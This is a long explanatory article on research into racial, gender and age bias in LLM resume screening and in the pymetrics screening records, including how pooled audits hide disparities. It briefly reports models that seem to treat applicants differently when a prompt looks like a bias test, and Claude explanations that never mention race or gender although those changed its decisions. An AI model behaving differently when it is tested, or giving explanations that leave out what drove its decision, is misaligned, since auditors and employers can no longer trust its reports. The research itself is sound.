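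Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same resume, and usually got higher qualification ratings. If models from 2023 already favoured women in this test, a model's date cannot be the whole explanation. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites another test, by David Rozado, in which nearly all of the 22 models favoured women across 70 professions.

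Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The overall gap was under three cents on the dollar. The largest gap was 11 cents, for Mistral in consulting, but part of it may be due to chance, because it is the most extreme result among many hundreds of combinations of model, industry and prompt.

Because the researchers asked each question separately, the decision to hire cannot have caused the lower pay. The researchers suspect that the models overcompensate when a question looks like a test for discrimination. A question about salary may look less like such a test. Pay is set at the end of the hiring process, so a test of screening alone would have shown an advantage for women and missed the lower pay.

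### Race and gender together

An average for one race can hide opposite effects on men and women. If a model raised Black women's selection rate by two points and lowered Black men's by two, a test for race alone would show no effect.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises a 2025 audit in which Jiafu An and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o on more than 360,000 randomised resumes. The models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women, but the differences were only one or two percent.

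Black men's names also did worst in Wilson and Caliskan's tests. Black women's names had the advantage over Black men's in 66.7% of tests, and Black men's names had it in 14.8%. White women's and white men's names often did not differ significantly, but women's names had the advantage slightly more often than men's. These results are hard to reconcile with the overall advantage for men's names, and the counts of tests don't show why, because they leave out the sizes of the gaps.

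### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most name tests use a short, artificial prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts more like those an employer would write. All their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. With the short prompt, gaps in interview rates were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

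The race gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt included details of Meta. Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer "yes" or "no" directly. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, a possible explanation for this direction, made little difference.

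The written reasoning did not help detect the problem. The researchers examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni group. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Because a college signals more than race, the researchers tested whether race contributed to this gap. Using a separate set of examples, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between examples about Black people and examples about white people. While the model read the resumes, they shifted its activity along the direction of this difference to the midpoint between the two groups. This greatly reduced the college gap, which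 is good evidence that race was at least part of the cause.

It is not clear which detail of a realistic prompt matters. Gao and colleagues also gave the employer's name and location but did not describe its culture, and they found much smaller gaps. Their models and applicants were different too.

### Tests that find no gap, or the opposite one

The most careful test of recent models found almost no difference in how they treated applicants with different names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same profiles under different names in hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction for the number of tests.

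In hiring, resumes with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, or about 0.04 standard deviations. If that difference is real, the cutoff formula from the previous section gives an impact ratio of 0.94 when 15% of applicants pass and 0.90 when 1% pass. In the yes-or-no test, resumes with Black names passed 0.2 percentage points less often, and the margin of error rules out an advantage for them of more than 0.2 percentage points.

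That seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found larger advantages in most of the later models. But Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the applicant is borderline, and perhaps few of the 12 were.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found little or no effect of names in four models, using 210 resumes for 14 jobs. They tested names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with protected castes.

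Kitahara and Yamaguchi, by contrast, found bias against women and non-white applicants. They tested six small models that can run on an ordinary computer, and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Women's scores fell when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and non-white candidates' scores fell sharply when it asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The profiles stated each candidate's gender or race outright instead of signaling it through a name, and removing those labels showed that they caused most of the effect. The advertisements in the gender test also had different job titles, such as Regional Director and Patient Care Coordinator. Still, the result shows that the older direction of bias can appear in a model released after 2023.

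### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four profiles that differed in only one detail (the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood), the models declared a tie every time. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, they usually said it was a test for bias. Ties between identical resumes are therefore weak evidence that a model would treat different applicants fairly. In a disguised version, where the four profiles also differed in quality, the models said unprompted that it was a bias test only about 2% of the time.

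Rankings also depend on the order in which candidates are listed. The first candidate gained 0.11 places on average, roughly twice the largest effect of race in the same test, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the effect of order was larger. Roy and colleagues found that order also affected which of two resumes a model chose. Auditors who do not rotate the order can mistake an advantage of position for one of race.

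Wording can matter, as the experiments with company details and job advertisements show, but its effect is easy to overstate. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the race gap at first seemed to reverse. However, the Black and white names in that smaller sample were attached to different applications, and the effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 once they compared the same applications.

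Newer models seem to have smaller gaps on the whole, but results also depend on the design of the test. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black applicants by about a point in Gao and colleagues' test, but was one of the five models in which Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap overall.

The choice of cue may matter even more. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of indicating that a user is Black or white: a first name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations, and an explicit statement. Three models answered 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue.

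Names from three different lists affected the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. Different kinds of cue for the same group agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.66. With a single kind of cue, the answers changed almost identically for Black and white users (0.98). The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it indicated. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race did better. The result of an audit with only one cue would have differed from the result for most cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

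One reason is that models may not connect a name with a race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users from first names in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list, and from explicit statements in 99%. If a test finds no effect of names, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may not have recognized the group. The exact figures may not apply to resume screening, since none of these requests involved it and hiring tests often use surnames too, but the problem applies to any test that relies on names alone.

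Some changes in a model's answers are also noise. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite medical tests in which models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the same prompt. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in nearly 12% of pairs, but it favored the white applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. This is not a race gap, though an applicant's result can still depend on it. The same model passed 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a far bigger change than any name produced.

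The choice of comparison can also mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared resumes with names to the same resumes without them. One Gemini model scored an underqualified resume lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while a Claude model scored some strong resumes higher with any of the three. A researcher who compared only Black names with no name would have reported racial bias against Black applicants in the Gemini model and in favor of them in the Claude model.

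### What a name swap can and cannot show

A well-designed name swap gives causal evidence of disparate treatment by the model. It is less certain that the model is responding to race, because a name also hints at social class and may be more or less common in the training data. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, but doesn't remove an overall class difference between the groups' names.

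Name-swap tests miss any disparity that comes from the rest of the resume. A model that ignores names but rejects anyone with a six-month employment gap would pass, even if that rule removed far more women than men. A model that favors certain colleges, sports or verbs would also pass. The test holds these features constant, but among real applicants they vary with race and gender.

The test also doesn't show how an employer uses the scores. A difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale doesn't affect who gets an interview if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3 and no applicant is near 3, but it could if hundreds of applicants have almost the same score and the employer interviews only the top ten. An employer may also remove names before the model rates the resumes, or its recruiters may ignore the scores.

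An audit of a general-purpose model therefore cannot replace an audit of a hiring system built on it. A system could favour Black applicants by one point because of their names and still pass them at a rate ten points lower because of what it rewards elsewhere in the resume. Swapping names would detect only the first effect, while real applicants' results would show the two combined.

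## What do the records of a deployed screening vendor show?

Tests that swap names on applications use invented applicants, so researchers need a vendor's records to find out whom a screening tool turns away in practice. Vendors rarely share them. The main exception is pymetrics, whose models compare applicants' behaviour in online games with that of an employer's current staff. It gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, the company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

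Most of the positions were white-collar, but about one in eight applications was for work as a manual laborer or material mover. The researchers looked for gaps between racial groups and checked whether the models kept rejecting the same people.

### How pooling hides a gap

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, well above the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires.

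But nobody applies to all 1,746 positions, and US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios separately for each position, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
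| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Recommendations lost | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row shows how many more applications the models would have recommended if, at each affected position, the group had passed at the same rate as the most successful group. Asian applicants lost more recommendations in total because many more of them applied.

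Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a correction that should keep these to about 5% of the positions flagged, or roughly four of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants. The corrected results show adverse impact against white applicants in only four positions, against women in 17 and against men in one.

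An invented vendor with two positions shows how the pooled figures can look so much better:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 90 of 250 (36%) | 450 of 750 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio of 0.90 matches the one for pymetrics, yet the finance model recommends Black applicants at little more than half the rate for white applicants. Most Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where there is no gap, and this dilutes the finance gap in the pooled ratio. If the warehouse model had recommended 68% of Black applicants, a higher rate than for white applicants, the pooled rates would be equal.

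Bana told Smith that this second case, in which opposite gaps cancel out, is "roughly the pattern we found". Judging by the counts, dilution appears to matter more than cancellation, because so few positions show adverse impact against white applicants, though smaller advantages for Black applicants in other positions may have contributed.

Grouping similar jobs can also hide adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.81, which satisfies the rule, but eight of the 48 positions tested show adverse impact. Architecture and engineering is the only occupational group that fails the rule overall, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it contains at most a dozen positions.

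Pooling can also create a gap where no position has one. Suppose the warehouse recommends 30% of both Black and white applicants, and the finance firm recommends 60% of both. With the same applicants as before, the pooled rates are 37.5% for Black applicants and 52.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.71. A pooled result, good or bad, is therefore an unreliable guide to any particular position. In HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana advises employers to require the vendor, by contract, to provide selection rates by position and group.

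The figures are higher when race and sex are combined. Black women sent 43.84% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the corresponding figure for Black men is 35.43%. Part of the increase comes from the method, which compares each group with the most successful group. Combining race and sex creates more groups, and the highest rate tends to rise with the number of groups.

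### What the 26% figure means

News reports and summaries have often misstated the main result. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) also describes over 25% of Black applicants as "tainted by bias". The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* both give 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to affected positions. That figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions, as HR Dive correctly reported. The share of applicants is 30.70%.

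In the invented example, 250 of the 1,000 Black applicants applied to the finance job, and the model rejected 160 of them. At the white rate it would have rejected 100, so Black applicants lost 60 recommendations to the gap, or 6% of their applications. It is therefore a more serious mistake to conclude that the software rejected a quarter of Black applicants because of bias. The same calculation for pymetrics gives 11,513 lost recommendations for Black applicants, or 7.45% of all their applications, compared with 3.75% for Asian applicants.

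Nobody can identify which rejected applications make up the 11,513. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that they do not know what causes the disparities.

Two different figures of about 40,000 have added to the confusion. Lichtenberg's "nearly 40,000" is the number of applications Black applicants sent to affected positions, while Stanford HAI's 40,000 is the number of recommendations Black and Asian applicants together lost.

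The gaps at the affected positions were large, which the 7.45% average does not show. Dividing 11,513 lost recommendations by 39,986 applications gives an average gap of 29 percentage points between Black applicants and the most successful group. The gap for Asian applicants was 25 points. If 60% of the most successful group passed, a 29-point gap would mean that 31% of Black applicants passed, an impact ratio of about 0.5.

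### Why the vendor's checks missed it

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it tested each model before release and checked it again afterwards, because the mix of applicants can affect the results.

In 2020, the company paid an outside team to audit its pre-release test of new models. The test ran each model on data from past players of its games, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they fed the software distorted training data to see whether a biased model could pass the test, and none did. They did not examine results for real applicants or test whether the games predict job performance.

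A test on thousands of people is unlikely to have missed a gap of 29 points by chance. More likely, the people who applied to these positions differed from the players in the test, or some models did not go through the standard test. Wilson and colleagues inspected one model for which the client had requested extensive changes to the adverse-impact testing. They chose it because of that request, so it does not show how common such changes were.

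Before the new study, the company's own researchers had published results for 52 models in use. The ratio between Black and white candidates averaged 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues later found. They nevertheless describe the earlier work as finding nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

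BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), a later audit for New York City's law, also pooled the models. It reviewed the vendor's own calculations for 2022, in which 50.7% of Black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants passed, a ratio of 0.915. BABL AI gave the tool a "PASS" but stated that it did not certify the model as free of bias. The audit's tables also contain an error. One lists 197,821 men, but the counts of men by race in another add up to 237,416. The totals for men and women were probably swapped.

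Harver, which has owned pymetrics since August 2022 (Harver, 2022), did not reply to Lichtenberg's request for comment on the study, and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. Harver's most recent statement of its position may be a summary attached to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which predates the study and describes the company's tools as "fair and unbiased".

Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. A vendor that does not try to limit gaps may well do worse, but other vendors have not released comparable records. Pymetrics also volunteered its data, so it may not be typical.

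### Who is missing from the data

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to undercount the positions and people affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the employers that allowed the question and the applicants who answered it may differ from the rest.

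Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% gave it as their country, 54% gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a useful common measure, but a ratio below 0.8 for a position in London or Mumbai is not evidence about compliance with US law. The Asian figures may include many people applying for jobs in Asia, so they can't be treated as results for Asian Americans.

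The records end four months after Harver bought the company, so they cannot show how its current models behave. The last hiring stage they cover is the recommendation, so they have no information about interviews or hires.

### Rejected everywhere

About 534,000 people applied to more than one pymetrics position. Because the company reused gameplay, several decisions about a person could depend on one session of games. Although 42 models served more than one company, few applicants encountered the same model at two companies, so most repeated rejections must have come from different models that treated the same gameplay in similar ways.

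Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would happen if each position made its decisions independently. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all $k$ positions is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If three positions independently reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, 6% of people who apply to all three would be rejected by all of them. If the positions used the same score with different cutoffs, everyone below the lowest cutoff would fail at all three, and the figure would be 30%.

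Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were rejected from all four. About 3% would have been if the decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% under the same assumptions. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates differ between positions. When the researchers used each position's actual rate, they still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications.

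The 4% figure, which has attracted attention, represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four positions is more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people.

### Is the shared vendor to blame?

Some applicants are better suited to most jobs than others, so even employers with completely separate procedures would tend to reject the same people. More overlap in rejections than independent decisions would produce therefore does not by itself show that anything went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues have no measure of applicant quality, so they cannot say how much of the excess comes from differences in suitability.

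The researchers compared their results with a correspondence study from a similar period by Kline, Rose and Walters. In that study, assuming that employers' decisions were independent predicted the rate of total rejection well. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, the assumption predicted that 33.3% would get no callback, and 28.9% got none. With ten applications, the figures were 6.4% and 3.2%. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess of total rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

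This comparison is weaker than it looks. The fictitious resumes were designed to be about equally attractive, so employers had no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Kline, Rose and Walters also generally did not send the same resume to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat resumes as one person's if they shared a name and certain other details, such as membership of a political club. Real applicants would probably have been rejected repeatedly more often, even by employers with nothing in common. A fairer test would follow the same real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

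Pymetrics applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than expected from its fairly generous pass rates. But the comparison does not show that pymetrics shut out more people overall. With four applications, total rejection was almost three times as common at the ordinary employers, because a callback is much harder to get than a pymetrics recommendation.

### Could applicants escape by applying more widely?

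An applicant who fails at every position may be unsuited to all of them. Software allows researchers to check this because a model produces the same result for the same gameplay. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their gameplay through its models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. The results cover 939 people and 495 models.

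The least successful person received recommendations from 52 models, or 11% of them. Whether people failed at every position therefore depended partly on where they had applied, although the simulation does not show that they wanted the other jobs or were qualified for them.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic version that limited each person to models connected to their actual applications. If anyone had gone through both model A and model B, a person who had applied through A could now also apply through B. This raised the average number of models available to each person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how often all the drawn models rejected the person.

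The rate of total rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 depends on a few very unlucky people, since 0.1% of 939 is about one person. After 25 applications, a person is almost certain to have at least one recommendation, which allows a recruiter to consider them but does not guarantee an interview.

Bana told Smith that applying again through an identical process will not produce a new evaluation. This gives applicants a reason to try different employers and types of job, though they often cannot tell which employers share a vendor.

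### What a shared vendor adds to a gap

Algorithmic monoculture can mean that one algorithm dominates a sector. Kathleen Creel, another of the researchers, described to Smith a weaker but more typical form, in which employers use algorithms that make similar decisions because developers built them in similar ways from similar data. The pymetrics records mostly show this weaker form.

When only one firm has a gap, applicants from the disadvantaged group can apply elsewhere. Even if every firm has the same gap, further applications help as long as the firms decide independently. Suppose that every employer's tool rejects 50% of one group and 40% of another, and that each person applies to four employers:

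| How the employers decide | First group rejected everywhere | Second group rejected everywhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6.3% | 2.6% | 3.7 points |
| With the same score and cutoff | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

With independent decisions, the difference falls to about 0.1 points after ten applications. With a shared score and cutoff, it stays at 10 points however many employers people try. (The relative gap moves the other way: members of the first group are 2.4 times as likely to fail everywhere when decisions are independent, and 1.25 times as likely when they are not, but far fewer people in either group fail everywhere.)

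Pymetrics applicants were somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues do not break down repeated rejection by race, so it is not known how much the shared vendor added to the disadvantage of Black and Asian applicants.

Monoculture can also harm people who don't belong to a disadvantaged group. For example, one bad session of games can count against an applicant at many employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that agencies enforcing discrimination law have no authority over such rejections unless the rejections are linked to a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age.

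Using several vendors would reduce this risk only if their models made different mistakes. Models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or are built on the same underlying model. The number of vendors in a market is therefore a poor measure of how many separate chances an applicant has.

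## What is known about older applicants?

Researchers can change the race or sex that a resume suggests by changing only the name. Age is harder to isolate. A 60-year-old normally left education about 40 years ago, has worked much longer than a 30-year-old, and has had more time to fall ill, raise children or lose a job. Removing these differences from the resumes makes the older applicant look odd, but keeping them means the two applicants are no longer equally qualified.

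Age has no natural dividing line. US law on age discrimination protects people aged 40 and over, so studies often compare them with younger applicants, but this comparison can miss a penalty that starts at a later age. Suppose employers call back 20% of applicants under 60 and 10% of those aged 60 and over. If one in five applicants aged 40 and over is at least 60, the callback rate for the whole 40-and-over group is 18%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90 relative to applicants under 40. The ratio for applicants aged 60 and over is 0.50.

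### What counts as an equally qualified older applicant

Correspondence studies of age usually either give older and younger applicants the same amount of experience or give each applicant the amount expected at that age.

Suppose a 30-year-old lists eight years of work and a 60-year-old could list 38. An employer's callback rate rises by $e$ points for each extra year of experience on the resume, falls by $u$ points for each year the resume leaves unexplained, and falls by $P$ points because of age itself. If the researcher gives the older applicant $x$ extra years of experience, the measured gap is

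$$\text{older} - \text{younger} = e\,x - u\,(30 - x) - P$$

Let $P$ be 5, $e$ be 0.2 and $u$ be 0.1. The older applicant does 8 points worse with equal experience ($x = 0$) but 1 point better with a full career ($x = 30$). The employer's prejudice is 5 points in both cases.

Each design has a drawback. The equal-experience design tests whether an employer treats the same listed work in the same way, but it leaves 30 years of the older applicant's history unexplained. Listing a full career is more realistic, but the extra experience can hide the penalty, or add to it if the employer thinks the applicant is overqualified, in which case $e$ is negative.

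### How employers respond to older applicants

The economists David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button used both designs in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, a 2019 study of more than 40,000 applications to US employers. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Some older applicants had roughly the same experience as the youngest, and others had a work history that fitted their age.

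| Applicants | Callback rate, age 29–31 | Callback rate, age 64–66 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative jobs | 14.4% | 7.6% | 0.53 |
| Women, sales jobs | 28.7% | 18.4% | 0.64 |
| Men, sales jobs | 20.9% | 14.7% | 0.70 |

For administrative jobs, women of about 50 already had a lower callback rate than the youngest women, at roughly 10%.

Neumark, Burn and Button also corrected for the possibility that older people with identical resumes differ more from one another than younger people do in what they have learned since leaving school. If so, an employer looking for exceptional people might take more chances on older applicants, which would partly hide any prejudice against them. After these corrections, the evidence of discrimination against older women remained strong, especially near retirement age, but the evidence for men was considerably weaker. Part of this difference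 may come from the jobs, since the administrative applicants were all women and the security and janitorial applicants were all men. In sales, which included both, the ratios for men and women were fairly close.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a larger study by Kline, Rose and Walters, found a much smaller penalty. It signalled age with the year an applicant finished high school. Employers contacted 24% of all the study's applicants within 30 days, and the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for those whose graduation year implied an age over 40, an impact ratio of about 0.98.

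The age gap varied across firms, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, nearly twice the average gap. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 29% of firms would favour older applicants, and about 10% would penalise them by more than two points.

The broad over-40 group probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since women of about 50 already faced a large penalty in administrative jobs. The employers and occupations also differed. Kline and colleagues applied only for entry-level jobs at very large companies.

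### A rule that rejected people by date of birth

Software can disadvantage older applicants in three ways: an employer can set an age limit, a rule can use something closely related to age, or a model can learn a preference from its training data. The best-documented case of a tool in use involved an alleged age limit.

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In announcing the settlement, the EEOC said the company had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

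The rule came to light after the software immediately rejected a woman who had applied with her real date of birth. HR Dive reported that she applied again about a day later, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. This was in effect a correspondence study with one pair of applications. One pair was enough because the rule was absolute, but it would reveal little about a model that only took a few points off an older applicant's score.

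The EEOC sued in May 2022, and the court approved a settlement in September 2023. iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 per rejected applicant. It denied the allegations, and because the parties settled, the court never decided whether they were true. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by then. If it starts again, the settlement bars it from asking for a date of birth before making an offer or otherwise screening applicants by age.

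The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint in this case alleged only that the form asked for a date of birth and that the software rejected people above the two age limits. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule. The case is therefore good evidence that software can enforce an age limit on a large scale, but not about what machine-learning tools do, even though news reports often described it as a case about artificial intelligence.

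### Graduation years and other proxies

Deleting the date of birth does little to conceal age if the resume gives a graduation year. An applicant who finished a bachelor's degree in 1990 is probably about 58 in 2026. Deleting the graduation year as well still leaves the date of the first job. Employers can delete a name without losing any information about whether the applicant can do the job, but they cannot delete the whole work history without losing most of what they want to know.

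Ordinary filters, such as a maximum on years of experience, can also act as proxies for age. The rule against employment gaps of more than six months could likewise exclude a larger share of older applicants. Suppose everyone has a 2% chance each year of starting such a gap. After eight years of work, 15% of people will have had at least one, compared with 51% after 35 years. A filter that checks the entire work history would pass 85% of the first group and 49% of the second, a ratio of 0.58, even though older people are no more likely to start a gap in any given year. A filter that checked only the last five years would pass both groups at the same rate.

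Tests can raise the same problem even without dates. Some of the games pymetrics used were meant to measure processing speed, which tends to decline with age, so a model that scored faster applicants higher could produce an age gap.

### How a language model imagines older and younger applicants

A language model can also associate age with sex even without a real resume as input. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested this in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. In June 2024, they asked GPT-4o mini to write resumes for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age.

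Across 34,560 resumes written by the model, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women, so the gap in the resumes does not simply reflect the actual workforce. The model may have picked up the pattern from online text. In GPT-2 Large, an older model trained on such text, social categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories such as "intern" and "chairman of the board").

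GPT-4o mini then scored all the resumes, including some without names, from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and the advantage was greater for men. Older men had the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

These effects were small. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. With occupation and name held constant, ten additional years of age appear to have added about 0.4 points. At that rate, the 1.6-year age difference between the women and the men would add less than a tenth of a point.

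The result also does not show that the model prefers older people. The model wrote the resumes and could give older applicants longer careers, so it may have scored them higher for their experience. This resembles the design with $x = 30$, where experience can hide a penalty for age. Real applicants have their own dates and jobs, so the invented ages matter to them mainly if they let a model draft a resume and don't correct what it makes up.

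### Audits that change only the graduation year

Most name-swap audits of language models do not cover age. The main recent exception is *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which tested ten models with freely available weights, all released in 2025 or later.

The researchers gave each model a job vacancy and two invented profiles, and asked which applicant should get an interview. They changed the graduation year of one profile so that the person appeared to be either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old, and varied the race and sex suggested by the name. The test covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model made 121,600 choices, and the changed profile came first in half of them.

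All ten models chose the older applicant less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. If the models chose the changed profile half the time on average, the smallest and largest gaps would correspond to impact ratios of about 0.98 and 0.77. The models tended to choose Black applicants and women more often, as in most of the newer name-swap tests.

Bone and colleagues also tested an earlier version of each model, from before its developer had trained it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. That further training lowered the selection rate of older applicants by 3.6 points on average and disadvantaged them in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points, while Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1 shifted slightly in older applicants' favour.

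Gao and colleagues lacked this before-and-after comparison when they suggested that such training had reversed the racial gap, and it gives their idea only limited support. Two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, favoured white applicants by about 7 points before the training and had almost no racial gap afterwards. Across the other models, the average change in the racial gap was close to zero. Perhaps developers pay more attention to race than to age, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

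The same training also made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy. These matches explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before the training and 16.5% after it. Race, sex and age together explained only 1.6% even after the training, so the age gap is real but small compared with other influences on the models' choices.

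The study's design probably affected the result. The researchers changed the graduation year but not the jobs or skills, so an applicant who graduated in 1992 had the same work history as one who graduated in 2022. A model might have penalised the older applicant for achieving little in three decades, credited the younger one with unusually fast progress, or treated the older degree as out of date. Any of these would disadvantage older applicants whose resumes list only recent work, but they differ from penalising age itself.

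This may explain why the two experiments found opposite results. GPT-4o mini gave older applicants higher scores when experience could grow with age, while the ten models favoured younger applicants when experience was held equal. A single model that rewarded experience and penalised an early graduation year could produce both results. Testing this would require having the same models assess both older applicants with the same experience as younger ones and older applicants with full careers.

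Asking a model for its opinions about older workers is a poor substitute for testing how it chooses between resumes, because an employer could easily miss an age gap in those choices. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed with statements favouring older workers in hiring, and with the same statements favouring younger workers. All ten leaned towards older workers. Across the study's topics, however, the models disagreed with statements on one side more strongly than they agreed with the opposite statements.

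### When many models reject the same older applicants

Even a modest preference for younger applicants could matter more if many employers' models shared it. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. By this measure, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The rate for all applicants rose from 5.6% before the further training to 17.3% after it. Most of this increase came from the models agreeing more closely about qualifications, but exclusion rates differed more by age than by race or sex.

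All ten models compared each applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, and one of the two had to lose. Real applicants meet different rivals at different employers, so someone who lost every time in this test might still get interviews elsewhere. The figures therefore do not mean that a fifth of older people would fail to get an interview anywhere. The test also stopped at age 58, below the age at which Neumark, Burn and Button found the largest penalties.

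### How little is known about tools in use

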